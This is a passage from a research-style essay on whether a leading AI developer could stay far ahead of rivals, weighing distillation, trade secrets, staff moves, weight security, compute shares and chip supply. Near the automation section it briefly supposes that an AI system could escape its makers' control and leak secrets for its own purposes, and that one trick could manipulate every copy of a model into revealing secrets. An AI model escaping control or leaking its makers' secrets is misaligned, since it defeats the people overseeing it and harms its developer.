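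|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months | 24 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 4 months |

The best open-weight models have recently been about six or seven months behind the leading models. That lag fits a tenfold gap in compute only if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 60-fold a year. It also fits a fourfold gap and a yearly fall of 10- to 20-fold, which seems more likely. Ho's tenfold figure describes companies' total compute, and he finds that the gap in training compute has been smaller than one might expect.

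So a follower can match each of the leader's models fairly soon and still never catch up, because the leader also benefits from better methods and spends the delay building its next model. This is consistent with Ho's conclusion. But the formula implies that the leader needs an enormous advantage in compute to stay far ahead. If followers' costs fall 20-fold a year, raising the compute gap from tenfold to a hundredfold would only lengthen the delay from 9 months to 18. A leader would gain more if it could slow the fall in followers' costs.

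### Why copies seldom pass the original

A follower that catches up with the leader no longer has anyone to copy. Scaling01 suggests that catching up is easier partly because the leaders show which direction to take. Once a company has caught up, it has to test many directions for itself, and if it has less compute than the old leader, it can test fewer of them. If it finds something better, the old leader can copy it.

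A student that only imitates its teacher's answers is also unlikely to become better than the teacher overall. A student may surpass its teacher if the follower uses the teacher in other ways too. Some of the distillers that Anthropic described wanted tens of thousands of tasks for training their own models by trial and error. A model trained this way can find solutions that the teacher would have missed, at least where a program can check the answers. But the follower has to run those attempts on its own chips, so the leader's advantage in compute matters again.

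Followers can still overtake the leader in particular skills. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. Even a lead in one skill could matter if that skill is important enough.

### When the best model is not for sale

If a leader kept its best model to itself, followers could not train on that model's outputs. They could still distill older models, but they would gain less and less from this as the leader's models improved. If the leader also kept its best model's abilities secret, followers would not know that a new approach works.

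Suppose that other improvements reduce the compute needed for a given result tenfold a year, and that distillation makes a follower's compute three times as effective. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about six months behind with distillation and 12 months behind without it. The extra six months would ordinarily matter little, but during a software intelligence explosion they could be enough for the leader to pull far ahead.

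A leader could also sell a weaker version of its model and keep the stronger one. Scaling01 thinks Claude Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. If so, anyone who distills Fable 5 is copying a model that is itself a weaker copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that only one of the misuse cases it describes from December 2025 to August 2026 involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and that case was distillation. There may be only one because these models were new.

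Withholding a model slows followers less if a close rival keeps selling its own. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently been within about four months of each other, so a follower cut off by one could have learned from the other's model and lost only a few months. Secrecy would slow followers much more if the leader were already far ahead of its closest rival.

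## Staff moves, theft and secrecy at AI companies

A company that keeps its best model off the market still employs people who know how they made it, and any of them can join a rival. How much this helps the rival depends on how much compute the methods save.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

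where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* stands for the quality of the methods and data. They found *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, since Meta had trained the models in each family in the same way at different sizes. On average *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, every year.

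If a company could keep a year of this progress to itself, a rival would need six times as much compute to match it. To match a $500 million training run, the rival would have to spend $3 billion. The next table shows the same calculation for shorter periods, and for the fourfold and twentyfold rates estimated from two of the Llama families individually.

| Progress kept secret | 4-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 20-fold a year |
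|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times the compute | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 2.4 times | 4.5 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 6 times | 20 times |

The full range of estimates is even wider, from no improvement to a 50-fold one. The sixfold rate also includes widely known methods. If only a quarter of one year's progress is secret, the secrets are worth about three months of progress, or 1.6 times the compute.

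Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. If so, outsiders relying on those estimates have credited chips for some of Anthropic's progress that came from better methods. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find those methods.

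### What the secrets consist of

Some methods are valuable only to a company with a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to reconstruct the efficiency gains up to 2023. It attributed 88% of them, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, and to a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data. Both changes save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The largest models tested had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for modern models are extrapolated from much smaller ones.

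The first change, the transformer, had produced a gain of about 350-fold by 2023, equal to more than three years of progress at the sixfold annual rate. Google researchers published it in 2017, and DeepMind researchers published the second change in 2022. Other companies might have found the transformer soon anyway, but a company that made a discovery this large today would have much more reason to hide it.

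A small developer may also be unable to tell that a method works if it helps mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that saves only about 10% in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Someone who can only do the small run might well discard it. The valuable secret is then simply that the method works at scale, which any employee can remember. A thief with few chips could make little use of that secret, so scale-dependent methods protect a leader from small rivals better than from large ones.

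Such methods don't require the largest budgets, though. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at scale.

Much of the progress may come from data instead. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made pre-training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose slightly less than twofold a year, well below sixfold, though the experiment covered only small runs and left out post-training. A researcher who changes jobs can remember how to filter data, but the new employer still has to build the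 dataset.

Many of the other secrets are probably in post-training. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

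### Researchers who change employers

AI researchers often move between the leading companies, mostly toward Anthropic. The investment firm SignalFire (2025) tracks careers using data on hundreds of millions of workers. It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and almost eleven times more likely in the case of DeepMind (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired in the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

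More recent figures come from the data company Zeki. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, or 60% in total (Fortune, 2026). DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one it lost in the spring of 2023, but about two by the summer of 2026. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

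These ratios are a poor measure of leakage because they depend on how fast a company is growing. If two companies each lose 50 researchers in a year, and one hires 100 people while the other hires 1,100, their ratios are 2 and 22, even though the same number of people have left each company with knowledge of its secrets. The direction of the moves is more informative. Anthropic, one of the two leading companies in September 2026, was gaining far more people from its rivals than it lost to them. Staff moves, which are usually counted as a form of diffusion, may therefore have helped a leader at least as much as its followers.

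In June and July 2025, Meta tried to catch up with other leading AI laboratories by hiring many of their researchers. According to Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), these included OpenAI's entire three-person office in Zurich. A year later, Meta's best model was still about six months behind the frontier on Epoch's index, roughly level with DeepSeek's. Meta might have been further behind without the new staff, and a new team needs time to produce results. But the people Meta hired knew their former employers' methods only as of mid-2025, and those employers kept improving those methods.

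Sometimes a whole group leaves and sets up a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in June 2026 it overtook OpenAI on Epoch AI's index. By mid-September OpenAI was ahead again, with a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Anthropic is the clearest case of a leading project creating its own closest rival. Other groups have found it harder to compete. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, which investors valued at $12 billion. In January 2026 several of its key employees returned to OpenAI within a week, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). They took anything they had learned at Thinking Machines back with them.

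Pay gives a rough idea of what companies think such people are worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive accused him of exaggerating how common such offers were. Such sums may be rational. If one person's knowledge advanced a company's research by three months, then at the sixfold rate it would save the company about $280 million on a training run that costs its rival $500 million. But an employer also pays for the researcher's future ideas, and perhaps to deprive a competitor of them, so pay doesn't measure the value of secrets alone.

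### What the law can stop

Most of the leading American AI companies are in California, where courts enforce almost no non-compete clauses, so an engineer can leave one company and immediately start at a rival. British courts do enforce such clauses if they are reasonable, and DeepMind, which is based in London, has reportedly kept some departing staff away from competitors for up to a year. Since followers trail the leaders by about six or seven months, they may have worked out much of what a departing researcher knows before a year-long restriction ends.

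Trade-secret law applies everywhere in the United States, but it works best against people who copy files. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken source code and other confidential information to their new jobs there. A federal judge dismissed the case for good in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced an xAI engineer to take secrets, or that he had revealed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Even a win would have come after nine months, which is longer than most of the leads that such secrets protect.

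Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets* reports that Apple has also sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees. Apple later said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information. The dispute is about consumer devices, so it is evidence of how freely people move between technology companies but not of how AI methods spread.

Criminal law is a stronger deterrent, but it does not always prevent leaks. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres while involved with technology companies in China. He began copying in 2022, and prosecutors charged him in 2024.

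### Keeping methods and weights inside

Companies have become more careful about what they publish. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. At the sixfold rate, if every method stayed secret for that long, the delay would be worth 2.4 times the compute. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had restricted information between groups of staff. While o1 was in development, employees could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who also had access to the project.

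Outside evaluators have run into this secrecy too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to keep back information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in general METR reported no further redactions that mattered to its conclusions. That report was about AI agents acting without permission, which may be less commercially sensitive.

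A model's weights are in some ways easier to protect than the methods behind it, because the weights are very large files, while a description of a training method might fit in an email. If the weights take up a terabyte and the company lets only a gigabyte an hour leave the computers that hold them, an intruder would have to go unnoticed for almost six weeks to copy them. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, along with a rule that more than one person must approve access. It intended these protections to stop criminals and most other attackers, but did not claim they would stop a state that specifically targeted Anthropic.

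In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND set out five levels of protection for model weights. A company at the fourth level could withstand ordinary operations by the most capable states, and one at the fifth could withstand their highest-priority operations. They thought no company could reach the fifth level yet, and that reaching it would take years and require government help. Research methods are probably even less safe than weights. The New York Times later reported that in early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI keeps its models.

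A leading company can probably keep its weights from commercial rivals, but it should not count on keeping them from a determined state. Its methods are likely to reach well-funded rivals within months, mainly through people who break no laws.

### Whether automation would end the leaks

Kokotajlo had a good argument for expecting an automated company to leak less. AI systems do not resign, talk to friends at other companies or found startups. If they did all the research, very few people would need to know how it worked.

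How much a company gains by limiting who knows a secret depends on how many people still know it. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance each year of passing it on, independently of the others. The chance of a leak within a year is then 87% with 100 people and 18% with ten, while with 1,000 a leak is practically certain. If the takeoff lasts only six months, the chance with ten people is about 10%. Leaks through people would become rare only if the company cut the number of insiders to a few dozen or fewer, and those few would have to supervise everything the AI systems did.

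Pressure for oversight works against secrecy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Redacting what the evaluators publish does not limit what they learn. They add only a little to the risk of a leak because they are few and have agreed to confidentiality, but some of them also work inside competing companies. In late 2026, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist published loss curves as part of a discussion about slowing AI development. Each company could also see from these curves how well the other's pre-training was going, though not how to match it.

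Other outsiders would be harder to remove. Cloud companies run the computers that hold many of the leading models, and Google, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, also competes with it. Governments test some models before release. Customers can distill the models they pay to use, unless the company stops selling access. A project could stop selling during a short takeoff, but it would struggle to operate without whoever runs its data centres.

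AI systems that do research create a new risk. An engineer who leaves OpenAI takes only part of what the company knows, so OpenAI would have to lose many engineers before a rival could reproduce its whole research staff. A thief who copied the weights of an AI researcher would get the entire staff at once, and might also get years of the company's methods, since AI researchers would probably record their work in full and might have trained on those records. Automation would make leaks rarer but each one much more damaging.

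Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a trick that got one copy to reveal a secret would probably work on the others. A spy has to win over human employees one by one. An AI system that escaped its makers' control might also give secrets away for its own purposes.

Kokotajlo's argument for a local takeoff is strongest when the takeoff is fast and the project stops selling its products, has very few insiders and guards its weights well. Any leak may then come too late to help rivals. The argument is weaker if a state is trying to steal the weights, because the stolen AI systems could keep doing research to improve themselves. But they would need chips to run on, and a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute could run only about a tenth as many of them. It would fall behind again unless it got more compute.

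## Computing power and its division between research and customers

If one project controlled most of the world's compute, its rivals could fall far behind even with the same knowledge. No company is close to controlling that much, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world.

### Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of it. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave separate estimates for the five companies. These estimates include compute used for research, training and serving customers. They are measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do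 as many calculations per second. The last column of the table divides each estimate by 16 million, Epoch's central figure in May for all the AI compute then in operation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
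| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five companies had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the total. The total is uncertain because chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation usually takes three months, 16 million were running, but if it takes six, only about 12 million were. With the six-month delay, the five companies' share would probably be just under half. It would be 51% if they still had 6.1 million running, but Google and Meta would also have fewer working chips. OpenAI's share would be about 15%, compared with about 20% for the fictional leader in *AI 2027*.

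Much of the remaining compute has little to do with leading AI models. Google and Meta use large numbers of chips to choose which advertisements and posts people see, and Google also rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic. Smaller developers, open-weight models and programs for biology or image generation also use some of it.

Compute is much more concentrated by country than by company. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American government could therefore gain a majority share by taking over existing chips, which no company could do.

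### How reliable the estimates are

Of the five, only OpenAI has published figures for its capacity over time, measured in electrical power. It had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the power for servers and other equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million H100s. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as much computing, so a fleet of only GB200s would have been equivalent to 2.3 million H100s. Epoch assumed that OpenAI had the same mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling, which gives the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending and the price of renting chips gives 1.6 million.

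The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it comes largely from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Both figures could be right if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or if its Amazon and Google chips were cheaper.

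Epoch estimated that DeepMind used 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Google owned roughly 5 million, and Epoch estimated that 69% of them were running and that DeepMind used 46% of those. The 46% is mostly guesswork, and the true share could be from a third to two thirds.

Counting H100-equivalents may also understate the advantage of new chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

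### When two companies could use most of it

OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch used these rates for a simple projection. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total, their share after *t* years is

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

The share is 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. The result is sensitive to both growth rates. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the total would eventually grow at that rate too if that trend continued.

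| Two leaders' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Time to 40% | Time to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |

The leaders' spending on compute is still rising quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's is tripling each year. Because chips have been getting about 30% more cost-effective each year, that buys nearly fourfold annual growth in compute.

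However, these are the combined shares of two rivals. OpenAI had about 59% of the pair's compute at the end of 2025. If it kept that proportion, it would take about five years to reach half of the world's compute, even at the fourfold and threefold rates. Its proportion will probably fall, because Anthropic has been growing faster.

The leaders' growth would also have to slow as their share of total compute approached 100%, because they could then grow only as fast as the total. Epoch estimates that companies will soon be investing about $1 trillion a year in AI chips and data centres. To keep the leaders' compute growing fourfold a year after that, investment would have to more than double every year. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

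A leading developer can also gain compute by renting existing chips from a rival. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. A developer that falls behind may earn more by renting out its chips than by using them, and the highest bidder may be one of the leaders.

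### Why a share of compute is not a share of research

OpenAI's share of AI research compute depends on which chips are counted. In 2025 it used about half of its 11% of the world's compute for research and training, or 5% to 6% of the world total. But most of the world's chips were not being used to develop leading AI models. If the other four companies also devoted half of their compute to research, OpenAI had about 28% of the five companies' research compute. This excludes Chinese developers. If research were proportional to compute, OpenAI would need to become about 2.6 times as productive to match the other four combined.

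Doubling a project's compute less than doubles its rate of progress. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a project with twice as many chips progresses only about 1.5 times as fast. A project with half of all research compute, facing five rivals with a tenth each, would then progress about 2.6 times as fast as any one of them, despite having five times the compute. If the five rivals shared all their results and avoided repeating each other's work, together they could keep up with it.

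The quality of a company's methods matters too. DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet by September 2026 Google's best model was about five months behind Anthropic's on Epoch's index.

Some of the compute that runs a company's models is also outside the company's control. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI models that it runs on its own chips. Epoch estimates that these chips might increase OpenAI's total compute by as much as 25%, but OpenAI probably could not switch them to research.

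### Research, customers and revenue

OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about half of it on research and training. That share was higher in 2024, when most research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments still took up most research compute in 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for customers, more than a quarter for experiments and less than a quarter for final training. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion in 2025, mostly on research and training.

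Anthropic's 2026 figures come from the prospectus for its planned share sale and a later amendment. The table combines first-half figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) with second-quarter figures from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Third-quarter revenue comes from Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026), and the share of it spent on compute, 58%, comes from Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026). OpenAI's revenue comes from a leaked financial statement quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

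| Company and period | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $16.3 billion | $0.80 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.66 |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.07 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

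In 2025 investors had to pay for part of both companies' compute. By the middle of 2026 Anthropic's customers were paying for all of its compute, including what it used for research. Research's share of the compute need not have fallen, since Anthropic may have charged more or served each customer more efficiently. These accounts do not separate research compute from the rest.

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. In August, *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year and Anthropic's at $65 billion.

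Running finished models is also becoming part of research. OpenAI's researchers use AI agents to write code, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that this use, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so either the growth will soon have to slow or OpenAI will have to move chips from customers to research.

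### Whether to sell or withhold

For each chip, a company can compare the gain from serving customers with the gain from research. Serving customers earns money to buy more chips later, while research may lengthen the company's lead now but earns nothing until the results reach a product.

Anthropic's third-quarter figures allow a rough estimate of the revenue from serving customers. If half of its compute served customers, as at OpenAI in 2025, each dollar spent on that compute brought in about $3.40. Suppose a company has 100 chips, uses half of them for customers at this rate, and spends all its revenue on chips for the following year. It can then afford 170 chips in the second year and 289 in the third. A company that sells nothing but has enough savings to keep 100 chips running can use all of them for research. The table counts research in chip-years (one chip working for one year).

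| Year | Research by the company that sells | Total so far | Research by the company that withholds | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 85 | 135 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 145 | 280 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 246 | 525 | 100 | 400 |

The company that withholds has done more research at the end of each of the first three years, but less by the end of the fourth. It is therefore better off keeping its chips for research if a decisive advance is one or two years away, and better off selling if the advance is four years away. Real companies also pay staff and other costs, so a company that sells would take longer to catch up in research than it does here. But the company that withholds might run out of savings and have to sell.

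Such a decision should depend on the income from one more chip, which may be lower than the average income per chip. It is probably not much lower at present, since companies are short of capacity. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Selling access to the model also lets rivals distill it, a harm that the revenue figures don't include.

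Christiano's objection to Kokotajlo's model was that a project that sold nothing would run out of money. Anthropic could now operate without revenue for a while. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) reports that the company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its compute cost about $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If this cost continued to grow fourfold a year and Anthropic had no revenue, the $122 billion would pay for about 14 months of compute. The $200 billion or more that Tully expected it to have after selling shares could pay for about 18 months. That is long enough for many of the fast takeoffs people have imagined, but not for one that takes several years.

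But Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic has also committed to spend more than $895 billion on compute, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, well above what Anthropic now earns. Many of the contracts cannot be cancelled, so Anthropic would have to pay even for capacity it did not use.

Lenders would also have much less reason to finance chips for a company that stopped selling to customers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt that investors provided for chips and data centres for Anthropic, which they expect Anthropic to repay through its rent. Anthropic was earning less than $9 billion a year when it announced the plan, so the investors were lending against revenue it had not yet earned. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of the debt.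 A further $4.5 billion came without that promise and at a higher interest rate, 8.5% compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. Because expected sales can attract loans, a chip that serves customers can help pay for more chips than its own earnings would buy.

A company that withheld its best model would also help its closest competitor. Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, and many have no long-term contract. If all of Anthropic's customers switched to OpenAI, they could add about $17 billion a quarter to the roughly $10 billion OpenAI was earning. OpenAI would not have enough chips to serve them all at once, but it could borrow against the expected income to get more. The risk would be smaller if Anthropic withheld only its newest model and kept selling the previous one.

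### Broad automation or research

Over the longer term, the choice between research and customers depends on where AI is most valuable. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden mention as sceptics about a long software explosion, argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that most of the value will come from ordinary work across the economy. Research is a small part of the economy. It also takes many different abilities, so an AI that could do all of a researcher's job could probably do most other jobs too. If so, a company that reserved its chips for research would give up its largest market just as that market opened, and a rival that sold its AI could use the revenue to buy chips.

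A company can gain more from research than the size of the research market suggests, even though most of the revenue may well come from elsewhere. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses a tenth of them for research for a year, and the results double the amount of work each chip can do. The company gives up a tenth of one year's sales and can then serve twice as many customers with the same chips. It also doesn't have to persuade anyone else to adopt its AI, because it is its own customer, or wait for robots, because AI research is digital.

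AI may also automate a good deal of AI research before it can do most other jobs. You and Bye suggest that revenue accelerated in 2026 because coding agents had become good enough around the end of 2025, and much of AI research is coding. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or building AI that improves AI. He says Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

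The choice therefore depends more on how quickly research returns diminish than on the size of the market. If *r*, Eth and Davidson's measure of those returns, is well below 1, the gains from extra research soon fade and the company should use its computing power to serve customers. If *r* is above 1 and a shortage of chips for experiments does not limit research, a few months of heavy investment in research could be worth more than years of sales.

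### What companies did with their best models in 2026

In 2026 the leading companies kept selling very capable models, though sometimes after a delay or only to some customers. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for more than a month before its launch in April. In November Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Restricting access in this way does little to lengthen a company's lead, because ordinary customers, including those who want to distill the model, can still buy most of its abilities.

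The American government has also restricted which models companies could sell. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A separate executive order that month called for a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine leading models for up to 30 days before release.

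Such measures could strengthen a local takeoff if they stopped a company from selling a model but not from using it. The company could use the chips that would have served customers for research, and rivals would have no outputs to copy. A 30-day wait sets followers back little at today's pace. But if AI were making research ten times faster, the developer would make as much progress in those 30 days as it would in about ten months at the ordinary pace.

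Both leading companies also have unreleased models. On 5 December 2026, they announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say how strong these models are in general, but it would be surprising for both to have made such discoveries by the same date if one company's models were far ahead of the other's.

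## Dependence on outside chips, electricity and factories

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies, which buy many of their chips from Nvidia. Nvidia relies on factories in Taiwan, and those factories rely on machines from a single Dutch company. A project with far better software than anyone else would still depend on these suppliers for new chips, and on other companies for the electricity to run the chips it already had.

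### From design to working chip

The table lists the main steps in making and running an AI chip. The last column gives a rough estimate, based on recent projects, of how long it would take to replace the current suppliers.

| Step | Who controls it | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | 2 to 3 years |
| Lithography machines | ASML | About 10 years |
| Fabrication | TSMC | 5 years or more |
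| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Several years |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | 1 to 2 years |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta and others | Months |
| Data-centre buildings | Cloud companies and developers | 4 months to 2 years |
| Grid connection | Local utilities | Up to 7 years |
| Gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi | 3 to 6 years |

Nvidia's strength in design comes partly from the large amount of code researchers have written for its chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) finds that Nvidia accounts for about 91% of the AI chips mentioned in research papers.

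Lithography machines use light to print a chip's circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML could build about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026 and planned to raise that by 30% in 2027 (ASML, 2026). Another 30% increase in 2028 would bring capacity to about 110 a year. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that by October the company expected to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and that some customers were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030.

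China has tried hardest to replace ASML. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but their technology is behind TSMC's.

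High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK hynix makes more than half of it, Samsung a quarter and Micron the rest, according to ITdaily's *SK Hynix Has Already Sold out its Memory Production Capacity for 2026*. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027* (2026) reports that Samsung warned in April 2026 that significant memory shortages would last through at least 2027.

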